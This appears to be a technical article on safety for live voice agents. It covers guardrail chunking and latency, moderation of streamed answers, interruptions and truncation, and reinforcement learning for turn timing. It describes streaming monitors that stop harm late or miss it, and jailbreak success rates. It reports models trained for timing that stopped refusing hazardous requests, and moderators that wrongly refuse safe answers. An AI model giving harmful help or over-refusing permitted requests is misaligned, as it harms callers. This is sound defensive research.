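Developers can reuse a text chatbot's written rules, but an interval between checks that works for text may be far too long for speech. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, collects streamed text into chunks of tokens and checks each chunk once it is collected. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the default chunk as 200 tokens, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous chunk for context. In English, 200 tokens is about 150 words, or about a minute of speech at 150 words a minute.

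By default, the toolkit also passes the text on before checking it. If a voice agent generated text at the pace of speech, the caller could hear a forbidden promise in the first sentence almost a minute before the check began.

The language model in a cascaded system usually writes much faster than that. At 100 tokens a second, it fills the first chunk in two seconds. By then the caller has heard at most two seconds of speech, but the synthesiser has received text for the whole minute. If the check fails, the toolkit ends the stream with an error message, and NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* makes the calling program responsible for any objectionable text already sent. A voice program that ignored the error could still speak all the text it had received.

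The same article claims that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content from reaching users. That is true only if the developer changes a setting so that the system checks each chunk before releasing it. The caller would then wait two seconds, plus the time for the check, before hearing anything.

Smaller chunks help, but they give the check less context. NVIDIA warns that checking 128 tokens at a time may miss violations that cross from one chunk to the next. Even a chunk that small takes 38 seconds to speak, and the 50-token chunks in NVIDIA's low-latency example take 15 seconds.

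OpenAI's toolkit for its turn-based voice models checks the transcript more often, by default every 100 characters, which is about 17 words or nearly seven seconds of speech. OpenAI says the check can often cut off unsafe output before the user hears it, because the model writes the transcript faster than the device plays the audio. A model running at eight times playback speed would produce 100 characters in under a second. A full-duplex model's transcript doesn't run ahead of the audio this way, so with the same setting the caller could hear nearly seven seconds of speech before the first check. For GPT-Live, OpenAI instead advises developers to process the accumulated text whenever meaningful new information arrives.

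In cascaded systems, developers can also add a check between the language model and the synthesiser. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial, describes a buffer there that collects text until a sentence ends, so that the synthesiser receives complete sentences. A developer could check each sentence at the same point. A twelve-word sentence lasts about five seconds, so a half-second check of the next sentence could finish while the current one plays, and only the first sentence would start late.

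For text guardrails, OpenAI recommends blocking the reply until every check has finished if the work needs high assurance or has to meet compliance rules, and streaming it for low-risk uses that need quick replies. A refund call has to follow company rules and also needs quick replies, so developers can't choose between the two from this advice alone. Blocking is the default for text, but for GPT-Live OpenAI advises most developers to run checks while the conversation continues.

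Even in streaming mode, OpenAI's text guardrails check the user's request before the model starts to write. Developers can run a similar check with the turn-based voice models by switching off automatic responses and triggering each reply themselves, which OpenAI suggests for moderation. GPT-Live, however, decides when to speak, and OpenAI tells developers who move to it to remove these triggers. Even if developers hold back the backend's answer, GPT-Live can still speak while it waits, and could tell a caller that her refund is on its way.

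### Holding speech until it passes

To check every word before the caller hears it, a developer has to hold the audio in the player or in a relay. OpenAI's instructions for this are short and leave several difficult decisions to the developer.

The program first has to divide continuous speech into segments. GPT-Live supplies no detector for this, so the developer runs voice activity detection on the model's output and cuts the audio at the pauses. The program then has to wait for each segment's transcript. Matching transcripts to segments is inexact because the transcript's timestamps are approximate and, according to OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live*, audio sent over the main WebSocket connection has no timestamps.

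The caller waits longer than the check takes because the model must first finish producing the segment. GPT-Live takes about two seconds to produce a two-second segment, so with a half-second check, the caller hears it about 2.5 seconds after the model began. If the next segment lasts five seconds, the first will finish playing three seconds before the second is ready, leaving a silence in the middle of the answer. Shorter segments reduce the wait but give the check less to judge. A pause also doesn't mean that the model has finished its answer.

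If a segment passes, the program plays the original audio. If it fails, has no transcript, or takes too long to check, OpenAI advises developers to discard it and use a safe fallback. If one check in fifty exceeds the time limit, a call with sixty segments will contain about one needless fallback on average. A longer limit would mean fewer fallbacks but longer silences.

The fallback phrase has to work both when a sentence is forbidden and when a harmless sentence is checked too slowly. "Let me look into that" suits both cases, as long as the assistant then does so, whereas "I can't help with that" would often be false. Playing a recording of the phrase is safest, because speech newly generated by the model would also need checking.

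Discarding one segment can change the meaning of the others. Suppose the assistant says "We do refund headphones", pauses, and adds "but only within thirty days". If the first part passes and the check on the second times out, the caller hears only the first part, which is misleading without the condition. A program that discards a segment should therefore probably discard the rest of that answer too.

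An interruption can also make a check's approval out of date. Suppose the caller says "Actually, they were a gift" while the program is checking a segment of the assistant's speech. The program clears the audio it is holding, but the check then approves the segment. If the program acts on that approval, the assistant will talk over the caller to answer a question she has since changed. OpenAI therefore recommends giving each segment an identifier that links its audio, transcript, check result and playback state, so that the program can ignore any approval that arrives after an interruption.

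The program also has to detect the interruption. Pipecat, an open-source framework for voice agents, does not broadcast its usual interruption signal when it runs GPT-Live, because the model handles interruptions itself. The model may stop generating, but that doesn't clear audio the developer has held back for checking.

A segment that the program discards still remains in the model's conversation context. Suppose the program discards "I can refund the full ninety dollars" and plays "Let me look into that" instead. The caller answers "OK, thank you." In the model's context, this reply follows an offer of ninety dollars, so the model may treat it as acceptance and send the backend a refund request. Later it may mention "the refund I promised", which would confuse the caller and reveal the discarded offer.

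The developer can add an instruction saying that the caller did not hear the offer and that no refund has been approved. This probably helps, but the model can still draw on the offer because GPT-Live's commands for updating context add text and do not delete it. OpenAI advises developers to test how the conversation continues after they withhold speech.

### Interruptions and the stored conversation

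A similar mismatch can arise whenever a caller interrupts a voice agent. In OpenAI's turn-based interface, when the server detects the caller's voice, it cancels the reply in progress and notifies the developer's program. The program stops playback and reports to the server how much of the reply the caller has heard, say 1.5 seconds. The server then removes the unplayed audio from the stored conversation, a step OpenAI calls truncation. On browser and phone connections the server tracks playback and truncates the reply automatically, but on a WebSocket the developer's program has to track playback and request the truncation.

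The server can cut the audio at 1.5 seconds, but it can't cut the transcript at the matching word because the model lacks the information to align the two precisely. OpenAI therefore deletes the server's transcript of the reply, so that no unheard text stays in the context. The deletion makes failures harder to investigate, since callers may well interrupt just when an assistant says something alarming. A developer who wants to keep the transcript has to save its fragments as they arrive.

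*τ-Voice* instead estimates where to cut the text by assuming that text and audio advance together. If 40% of the audio has played, it counts the first 40% of the text as spoken. A long pause or a slowly read number would make this estimate inaccurate. Measuring playback can go wrong too. In a forum post, *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*, a developer describes phone calls in which truncation removed speech that the caller had already heard. This is a single report, but it shows that truncation can remove too much as well as too little.

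If the stored conversation includes speech the caller hasn't heard, the agent can misunderstand a clear reply. *PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers a booking at 10am and then generates a change to 2pm. The caller hears only the first offer and says "OK", and the assistant books 2pm. This can happen even when the speech recogniser and the language model both work correctly.

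When a caller interrupts a voice agent, a system called PACE gives the model only the part of its reply that had already played. PACE keeps a copy of the generated audio on the server, and the caller's device reports how much it has played. At an interruption, PACE records the playback position and briefly holds back the caller's new words. It cancels the old reply, corrects the model's context, and only then passes on the new words. In tests where the right answer depended on what the user had heard, PACE was 96.3% accurate, compared with 25.0% for a system that cancelled the old speech but did not correct the context.

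The 108 test cases were designed to provoke this fault, so the 25% does not measure how often ordinary calls go wrong. The comparison also does not show how much PACE would add to a system that already truncates correctly. Still, the gain suggests that stopping the sound is not enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that playback is only a proxy for hearing, because a caller may not be listening.

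*Voice-Light* (2026), another research system, builds its lasting conversation history only from audio that the user's browser confirms it has played. The browser reports every 80 milliseconds, so the history should be wrong by at most a fraction of a word. The system keeps cancelled words separately for diagnosis. This would also help safety investigators, who need to know both what the model tried to say and what the caller heard.

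A correct record does not show what the caller meant. People often say "ok" or "uh-huh" to show they are listening, without agreeing to anything. Popoca Moran and colleagues played an "ok" over the agent's speech in fifteen calls to each system. With default settings, the two cascaded agents usually stopped talking when they heard it, and often took it as an answer. One registered an agreement in three calls and the other in two. GPT-Live never did, though with only fifteen calls its true rate could be as high as about 20%.

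Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard that would also help here. It allows an irreversible action only if the action is based on a proposal that the caller's device has played. A developer could also require the proposal to finish playing before an "ok" counts as consent. An "ok" spoken over the proposal would then not commit the caller, and the agent would have to ask again, which would take a few seconds.

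## Moderation models that judge an unfinished answer

To check an agent's words during a call, a developer needs a moderation model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. Most moderation models are trained on complete answers. On a live call, however, the model has to classify the prefix, the part of the answer generated so far, and the rest of the sentence can change what the prefix means.

Suppose a caller asks a voice assistant how much paracetamol she can take, and the assistant begins, "The most you can take is". The sentence could end with the limit on the packet, or with advice to take as much as she likes. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a moderator of streamed text can make two extra errors, stopping an answer that would have stayed safe or recognising harm only after the user has received it.

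Training on complete answers alone makes a moderator slow to recognise harm. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same model on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark. The version trained only on complete answers flagged 61% of the harmful answers within their first two sentences, while the version also trained on partial answers flagged 89%. *NExT-Guard* argues that moderators built to judge complete answers already encode the risk of each token in their internal representations, so developers can monitor those representations without training on token-by-token labels. Both claims can be true, because a model's verdict may not reflect everything it encodes.

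### Detecting harm and forecasting it

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier system, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges an answer token by token to find the point where it becomes harmful. To label this point in the training data, its developers cut harmful answers short at successive tokens and had several language models continue them. They marked a token as the start of the harm only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe and another model judged the text up to that token unsafe on its own. They added the second condition because language models sometimes write something harmful after a harmless opening.

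Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe, so a single misclassified token can't stop the answer. The model scores about two points lower than the whole-answer version on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

A detector of this kind is supposed to wait until the harmful text exists. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a model called StreamGuard to forecast harm instead. Their example is the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a detector may pass it, but many of its likely continuations are harmful. StreamGuard estimates this quantity:

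V(prefix) = expected harmfulness of the continuations the model might produce

Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and a separate moderator scores each continuation together with the request and the prefix. Nobody can list every possible continuation, so the researchers sample some and take the average. For the paracetamol answer, four samples might look like this:

| Continuation of "The most you can take is" | Harmfulness |
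|---|---|
| "the daily limit on the packet." | 0 |
| "something your pharmacist can tell you." | 0 |
| "four grams in 24 hours, for most adults." | 0 |
| "as much as you need to stop the pain." | 1 |

V is therefore (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. Suppose the assistant continues, "The most you can take is as much as". If three of four new samples are harmful ("you need", "you like", "it takes") and one is harmless ("the packet allows"), V rises to 0.75.

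At StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5, the moderator lets the first prefix pass and stops the answer at the second, just before the bad advice. A threshold of 0.2 would stop the answer at the first prefix, but if the forecast is right, three out of four such stops would cut off a harmless answer. A threshold of 0.8 would let the assistant say at least one more word.

The best threshold depends on the intervention. In the earlier example, the thresholds were 1 in 11 for steering and 1 in 2 for hanging up, so a forecast of 1 in 4 justifies steering but not hanging up.

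Four samples give only a rough estimate. If the true value of V is 0.25, all four will be harmless about a third of the time. Kavumba and colleagues drew 16 samples for each prefix they labelled, which reduces that chance to about 1%. Four models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, wrote four samples each, and the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard scored them. StreamGuard therefore learned Qwen3Guard's standard for harm, including any mistakes in it.

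StreamGuard uses sampling only to prepare its training labels. At run time, it predicts V directly from the request and the prefix, which takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per token on a data-centre GPU, depending on model size. Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, it stops an answer only after two tokens in a row exceed the threshold.

### How often StreamGuard stops in time

Kavumba and colleagues tested the timing on 813 harmful answers from a public test set, each annotated with the sentence where the harm begins. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence and late if it came afterwards, and they counted a miss if the moderator never stopped the answer. To measure false stops, they used safe answers whose wording resembles that of harmful ones.

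The table compares versions of StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in its strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe. All the models have about 8 billion parameters.

| Moderator | On time | Late | Missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of samples | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest sample | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
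| StreamGuard, lowest sample | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The standard version of StreamGuard, which uses the average, had a recall of 95.1%, compared with 92.1% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It missed about 40 of the 813 harmful answers, while Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. Their rates of false stops were almost the same.

In the last two rows, the training label is the highest or lowest sampled score instead of the average. In the paracetamol example, these labels would be 1 and 0. Training on the highest score makes StreamGuard stop more harmful answers on time, but it also stops more safe ones. Training on the lowest score does the reverse, and the number of late stops more than triples.

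StreamGuard's performance also depends on which models write the samples. It was on time for 93.8% of harmful answers with samples from the smaller Llama alone, and for 85.9% with samples from the smaller Qwen2.5 alone. If a voice assistant with good safety training finishes risky openings harmlessly more often than any of these models, as it might, StreamGuard's forecasts of harm would be too high for it.

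"On time" is a lenient standard for speech, because a stop at the end of a five-second sentence meets it even though the caller has heard every word. Kavumba and colleagues do not report how many harmful words come before a stop.

The standard also has no limit on how early a moderator can stop an answer, so one that stopped every answer at the second token would score 100% on this test. The harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the examples, so a moderator could do well by judging the user's request and ignoring the answer.

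Lenin and colleagues found this fault in the first version of their streaming moderator. It correctly judged only 13.9% of pairs containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same request. About 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the request alone was often enough to predict the label. They then trained a copy on matched pairs, in which about half of the harmful answers began safely, and averaged the two models' weights. False positives across six benchmarks fell by 38%.

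StreamGuard is probably less prone to this fault, because its labels depend on how each prefix is likely to continue, so the opening of a refusal should receive a low score. Its low rate of false stops is some evidence for this, but the safe answers in that test mostly respond to harmless requests that sound risky. Kavumba and colleagues report no test on matched pairs.

The corrected HaloGuard has an average F1 of 83.6 on the six benchmarks, compared with 81.9 for StreamGuard, which is ten times its size. Its developers used its errors on those benchmarks to decide what to cover in the second round of training, so the score may overstate its performance. It still missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

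### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable judgments. Their SentGuard collects tokens until a sentence ends, checks the answer up to that point, and releases the sentence if it passes. During this check, the main model writes the next sentence, which stays hidden until it passes its own check.

Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and 7.41% of safe answers at some point. The averages for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, calculated from the published results, are 69.6% and 9.3%.

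The researchers built one of the five sets themselves, in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Without it, SentGuard's lead in early detection shrinks from 21 percentage points to 13, and the false-alarm rates are almost equal, at 8.1% and 8.5%. These figures can't be compared directly with StreamGuard's on-time rate, because Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the answer, while Kavumba and colleagues measure from the sentence where the harm begins.

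Each SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds and covers about ten tokens on average. A language model that generates 100 tokens a second produces ten tokens in 100 milliseconds, so waiting for the first piece of text and checking it would delay speech in a cascaded voice system by only about 140 milliseconds.

A full-duplex model produces words at roughly the pace of speech, so the same method would delay the assistant's first word by about three seconds, the time it takes to say ten tokens.

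### Reasoning about what may follow

Streaming moderators sometimes react to a single alarming word. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a moderator that stops an answer at "overdose" in "how to overdose", even when the answer is about preventing an overdose. In the FreoStream system, when the first moderator flags a token, a second model predicts in outline what the rest of the answer will contain and reasons about whether the whole answer would be safe. The system stops the answer only if both models judge it unsafe.

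The researchers built both models from the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and tested them on answers from GPT-4o. The rate of wrongful refusals on sensitive but harmless requests fell from 28.4% with the original Qwen3Guard-Stream to 7.2% with FreoStream. The success rate of jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a model into a harmful answer, fell from 17.2% to 12.5%.

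The reasoning step prevents most of the wrongful refusals, while the improvement against jailbreaks comes from extra training of the first moderator. Without the reasoning step, wrongful refusals rose to 28.7%, but jailbreak success fell slightly, to 12.0%, so the step lets a few more attacks through. With answers from DeepSeek-R1, another language model, wrongful refusals fell less, from 19.4% to 9.4%.

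In Kavumba and colleagues' test, the same small Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly stopped only 7.1% of safe answers, compared with 28.4% in Wang and colleagues' test. Much of the difference probably comes from the requests, since Wang and colleagues used several benchmarks designed to provoke needless refusals. So a false-stop rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to how often a moderator will interrupt ordinary calls.

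FreoStream lets the answer continue while the second model reasons, which is a problem for speech. If that model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 100 to reach a verdict, the caller hears another two or three words. FreoStream allows it up to 1,024 tokens, which would take about ten seconds at the same speed, and the caller would hear about 25 words in that time. The evaluation measured total running time and whether attacks succeeded, but not how much harmful text came out before each stop.

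### From text to speech

All these moderators read text, so developers can use them in a cascaded voice system with little change. If a full-duplex model generates text tokens along with its audio, a moderator can read those. StreamGuard's slowest version takes 9.5 milliseconds per token, well within the 45 milliseconds that Moshi had to spare in each frame, although the two measurements may have used different hardware. If the model generates only audio, the moderator has to work from a transcript, which adds delays and errors.

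SentGuard depends on punctuation to find the ends of sentences, and automatic transcripts can lose punctuation. Yu and colleagues describe audio as an unsolved problem for their method because harm may unfold continuously in sound "without explicit sentence boundaries". They expect audio moderation to need new ways to divide speech and label it for training.

Short spoken replies are another difficulty, because a rule that needs two unsafe tokens in a row can't stop a harmful answer that is only one token long. For example, a caller might ask "Can I drink with these tablets?" and the assistant might wrongly say "Yes", which may be a single token. HaloGuard also stops an answer on a single token if that token's score is at least 0.975, but the system would still have to hold the word back until the check finished, or the caller would already have heard the whole answer.

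A forecast of how an answer will continue also assumes that nobody interrupts the assistant. In a full-duplex conversation, the caller may cut in after "as much as" with a question that changes what the assistant says next. To forecast harm over the rest of the conversation, researchers would need to sample the caller's possible replies as well as the assistant's continuations, which none of the systems described here does.

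Text moderators also miss the harms that a transcript leaves out. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, list several that a moderator of sound has to detect:

- the voice of a child or an imitation of a public figure
- sounds that are not speech, such as gunfire, screams or sexual noises
- combinations of voice and content, such as sexual words in a child's voice or false news in a politician's

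AudioGuard has two parts that can run in parallel. One classifies the sound directly, and the other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Rules then combine the results, so a developer can, for example, allow a politician's voice but block it when the words are misinformation.

On test clips of speech, AudioGuard identified both the voice and the type of content correctly 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3 and 29% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. AudioGuard and Gemini 3 were almost equal at judging the content alone, at 93.6% and 93.4%, so most of AudioGuard's advantage is in recognising voices.

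The comparison may be unfair to the general-purpose models, because the test asked them to name any celebrity they heard. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and if GPT-Audio has similar training, some of its errors may be refusals. AudioGuard also did better on clips without speech, where nobody had to be named, getting 88% correct compared with 75% for Gemini 3 and 72% for GPT-Audio. Mixing background noise into the speech clips lowered AudioGuard's accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

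Kang and colleagues include voice agents among AudioGuard's intended uses but report tests only on finished clips, with an average processing time of 1.4 seconds. On a live call, a developer would have to split the audio into short windows. With two-second windows and the same processing time, a harmful sound at the start of a window would go undetected for 3.4 seconds, long enough for the assistant to say eight more words. Shorter windows would reduce the delay but give the classifier less audio to judge, and the published results do not show how much this would reduce accuracy.

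### The cost of a false stop

Wrongly stopping a voice agent mid-sentence can cause harm by cutting off a condition the caller needs. If the moderation model stops "It's safe to take both, as long as you leave four hours between them" after "both", the caller hears dangerous advice.

Even a low rate of false stops adds up over a conversation. StreamGuard wrongly stopped 4.5% of answers on its difficult test. At that rate, if the stops were independent, about 60% of calls with twenty answers would contain at least one false stop. The rate should be far lower on ordinary calls, and at 0.1% only about 2% of twenty-answer calls would be affected. But calls about medicines or self-harm resemble the difficult test more closely.

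One possible remedy is to pause playback at the first alarm while a second model decides whether the assistant should continue. In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, FreoStream made about three quarters fewer wrongful refusals than the original moderator. If a second judgment worked as well on speech, most false alarms would cause a pause of perhaps a second instead of cutting off the rest of the sentence. The pause would also keep the assistant from saying more harmful words while the second model decided. Researchers would still need to test this on live speech, where too many alarms would make the assistant hesitate constantly.

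## Training and testing models that listen while they speak

An external moderation model has very little time to act in a full-duplex conversation, so safety depends heavily on what the voice model has learned to do while someone is talking to it. Companies publish little about how they train this behaviour, but researchers can study it in two open models, Moshi and PersonaPlex. Kyutai, a Paris research laboratory, released Moshi in 2024. Nvidia built PersonaPlex on Moshi's architecture and, as *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) describes, added voice and text prompts that set the model's voice and role. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) calls GPT-Live's architecture similar to Moshi's, so some findings about the open models may also apply to GPT-Live, although its training may differ.

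Moshi works with three parallel streams: the user's speech, Moshi's own speech, and the text of what Moshi is saying (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*). All three advance in the 80-millisecond frames described earlier. An audio codec converts each frame of sound into eight codes. The first gives a rough version of the sound, and the rest refine it. In every frame, Moshi takes in the user's eight codes and produces eight of its own, plus one text token. That token is either a piece of a word or padding, which keeps the text in step with the sound.

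At 150 words a minute, a word lasts about five frames, so most text tokens are padding even in the middle of a sentence. A long run of padding means that Moshi is silent. Silence is therefore an output that the model has to produce in every frame while the user is talking.

### Refusing and stopping at the right moment

A full-duplex model can speak before the user finishes a request, so it can encourage a harmful plan that it later refuses to help with. If a user says, "I want to read my sister's messages while she's asleep, so how do I unlock her phone?" and the model says "yeah" after "asleep", that sounds like approval, and even a well-worded refusal afterwards only partly corrects the impression.

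The refusal also takes time to say. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for the best way to break into a house, and an improved version of Moshi replies, "Hi, I'm happy to help you, but I can't assist". At an even pace, the word "can't" comes about two and a half seconds into the reply, so a user who interrupts before then hears only an offer of help.

Stopping depends on the same frame-by-frame choices. If an assistant is reading out a patient's test results when a colleague walks in, and the patient says "stop", each further word discloses something private. Missing the "stop" is therefore a safety failure, even if every word is accurate and polite. In the turn-based systems described earlier, a separate detector can cancel the reply. Moshi has no such detector built in, so the model itself has to switch to silence. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark of conversational behaviour,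 tests eight actions, including "Stop", taking a turn, holding the floor and interrupting.

### Rewarding good timing

Developers first train these models to predict recorded conversations one token at a time. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, argue that this teaches timing poorly, because the length of a pause or the delay before a reply depends on many tokens together. Reinforcement learning can reward the delay directly. The model produces several continuations of the same recording, a program scores each one, and training makes the tokens in the better continuations more likely. Most of the projects described here use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each continuation with the others in its group:

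Advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

For example, four replies might begin 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.4 seconds after the user finishes. If the reward is minus the delay, the average reward is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.86, which gives advantages of about +0.93, +0.70, 0 and −1.63. This calculation doesn't depend on what the replies say. If the fastest reply was "Sure, first you" and the slowest was "I can't help with that", training makes the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely.

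Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *ASPIRin* how ordinary GRPO can affect what a model says. They trained Moshi with a reward that multiplies two timing scores. The first is the share of the model's utterances that overlap the user's speech by no more than a second, and the second is the share that begin within a second of the user finishing. Because the scores are multiplied, a model can't make up for constant interruptions by answering quickly.

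After this training, Moshi took over in 70% of the pauses in a set of natural recordings, up from 50%. GPT-4o's average rating of Moshi's answers to interruptions fell from 3.9 to 3.2 out of 5. When a user changed the subject to exercise routines, Moshi rambled about a friend's dog, repeating "you know" every few words. The total reward kept rising during training while the interruption score fell, so a developer who watched only the total would have missed the decline.

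### Separating when to speak from what to say

ASPIRin avoids this damage by training only the choice between speaking and staying silent. In every frame, the model scores each token in its vocabulary. ASPIRin adds up the scores of the word tokens and the padding tokens separately, then converts the two totals into probabilities of speaking and staying silent. Training then adjusts these two probabilities.

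Every word's score counts equally in the total, so a push towards speech raises the scores of "sorry" and "sure" by the same amount and leaves the odds between them unchanged. In practice this is only approximately true, because all the scores depend on shared network weights, which training also changes.

With ASPIRin, 5.4% of two-word sequences in Moshi's answers were repeats, compared with 11.7% after ordinary GRPO, and the quality rating was 3.7. Timing improved only modestly over the original Moshi. The trained model answered interruptions 0.17 seconds sooner, but it took about 0.11 seconds longer to reply at the end of an ordinary turn and took over in almost as many natural pauses. ASPIRin's main benefit is that it limits how much timing rewards degrade content. Hsiao and colleagues measured this degradation as repetition and irrelevance, and report no test of refusals.

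Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach called DuplexPO. They keep the full vocabulary but train only on short windows of recorded conversation in which timing matters, such as the moments around an interruption. For starting a turn, the reward is:

Onset reward = exp(−delay² / 2σ²)

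The delay is measured from when the person in the recording began to speak, and σ sets the tolerance. With σ at half a second, a reply that starts half a second early or late scores 0.61, and one a full second off scores 0.14. Other parts of the reward encourage well-placed listener noises and penalise the model for talking too long after an interruption. That penalty is close to a direct reward for obeying "stop".

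On a benchmark of hesitant speech, DuplexPO cut the average reply delay from 7.3 seconds to 0.24 seconds. It began talking over the user in 5% of cases, compared with 12% for Moshi and 15% for PersonaPlex. A version trained to imitate the same kind of conversations, without rewards, would rank first if only interruptions were counted, at 4%, but it waited 14 seconds before replying.

Better timing did not reduce the model's general ability. DuplexPO's scores rose slightly on all eight tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning, but none of these tests measures safety.

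Developers may also be able to adjust timing after training. *AdaptDuplex* (2026) describes a model that can be made more or less likely to take particular actions at run time by adding a fixed amount to those actions' scores. A medical helpline could in principle use this to make its assistant slower to start talking, though this would not improve what the assistant says.

### Safety after training on telephone calls

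Ohashi and colleagues found that training voice models to improve their timing can make them less safe. They trained Moshi and PersonaPlex with rewards for four skills: staying silent during a user's pauses, taking turns promptly, making listener noises at suitable moments, and responding to interruptions. To keep this training from degrading the content of the replies, they also used a language model to score transcripts for relevance and naturalness.

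They trained each model once on Fisher, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, and once on Seamless Interaction, which combines improvised scenes by actors with natural conversations. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime then tested each model in live conversations. In the safety task, it made hazardous requests over several turns, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how well the model recognised the hazard and kept refusing. The table gives the scores out of 5, with two other tasks for comparison.

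| Model and training | Following corrections | Tracking references | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2.34 | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| Moshi, Fisher | 2.82 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| Moshi, Seamless | 3.30 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 3.08 | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| PersonaPlex, Fisher | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.00 |
| PersonaPlex, Seamless | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.28 |

Training on Fisher improved PersonaPlex on both other tasks but lowered its safety score from 3.26 to 3.00. Moshi's safety score did not fall, and it rose considerably with training on Seamless.

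The fall may be partly due to chance. All the scores in the table are multiples of 0.02, which suggests fifty conversations per task. If scores for single conversations typically vary by about 1.2 points, two averages of fifty can easily differ by 0.26 with no real change in the model.

The transcripts give some further evidence. In the published example, the original PersonaPlex already fails to refuse a harmful request, but it speaks in complete turns, whereas after Fisher training it answers in fragments such as "Yeah". Ohashi and colleagues attribute this to the cooperative style of the telephone calls. The model learned from its own continuations, so it never had to copy the callers' words. But the rewards favoured a well-timed "yeah" and natural, relevant replies to casual conversation, as scored by a language model, and no part of them favoured a refusal.

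Kyutai's *moshika rl seamless* (2026), the description published with one of the trained models, repeats the warning that conversational style can affect safety and recommends rewards or constraints that take safety into account. The result also matters for DuplexPO, because Li and colleagues drew on Fisher too and their tests could not have detected such a loss. However, in *CharDuplex* (2026), a project on keeping a voice model in character, safety scores stayed close to their earlier level after interactive training.

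### Learning from what users disliked

An earlier Kyutai project, by Wu and colleagues, had a better outcome. The team let the public talk freely to Moshi, transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio for privacy. A language model, Mistral Large 2, flagged poor replies, including unsafe ones, and wrote better versions. A speech synthesiser then recreated the users' turns and voiced the new replies. Moshi learned from the pairs of original and improved replies to prefer the improved ones.

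Preference training usually compares whole answers, which *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* calls "fundamentally mismatched" with models that answer piece by piece. Kyutai's preference pairs for Moshi partly address this, because the two versions in many pairs differ in timing. Where Moshi had interrupted the user, the preferred version began after the user had finished, and where it had stayed silent, the preferred version answered.

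With the final set of 93,490 pairs, Moshi's average on two safety benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 77.8%. One of them, XSTest, tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones that sound risky. Accuracy on factual questions also rose from 36.1% to 39.2%.

Surprisingly, pairs that differed only in wording, on their own, lowered the safety average to 67.7%, while pairs that taught Moshi to answer instead of staying silent raised it to 77.2%. There were more than twice as many silence pairs, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that a model gets no credit for staying silent when asked a safe question. Some of the measured safety gain may therefore come from Moshi answering more often rather than from better judgment about what to refuse.

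Wu and colleagues also found that training worked better when it used only the probabilities of the text tokens. Including the audio codes lowered the safety average to about 70%. Ohashi's and Hsiao's groups likewise train through the text stream, and *WavAlign* (2026) limits its preference updates to the part of the model's output that carries meaning. A model that produces no text alongside its speech would need a different method.

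The contrast with the Fisher result probably comes from what the training rewarded. Kyutai's judge checked for unsafe replies, so refusals could be preferred answers. But most of the preference pairs covered only the first poor reply in a conversation, and the improved model's advantage was less consistent when people rated longer conversations.

### Interruptions, listener noises and background speech

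A model has to stop for some sounds and carry on through others. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by playing synthetic speech to five systems while they were talking. The set contained 200 interruptions with a new request, 99 listener noises such as "uh-huh", 100 remarks from the user to someone else, and 100 clips of another person talking in the background. The system should answer the new request after an interruption and continue what it was saying in the other three cases.

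| System | Answered interruption | Time to stop | Continued after listener noise | Continued after side remark | Continued after background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 0.23 s | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 1.42 s | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Moshi | 50% | 1.16 s | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 2.20 s | 93% | 99% | 30% |
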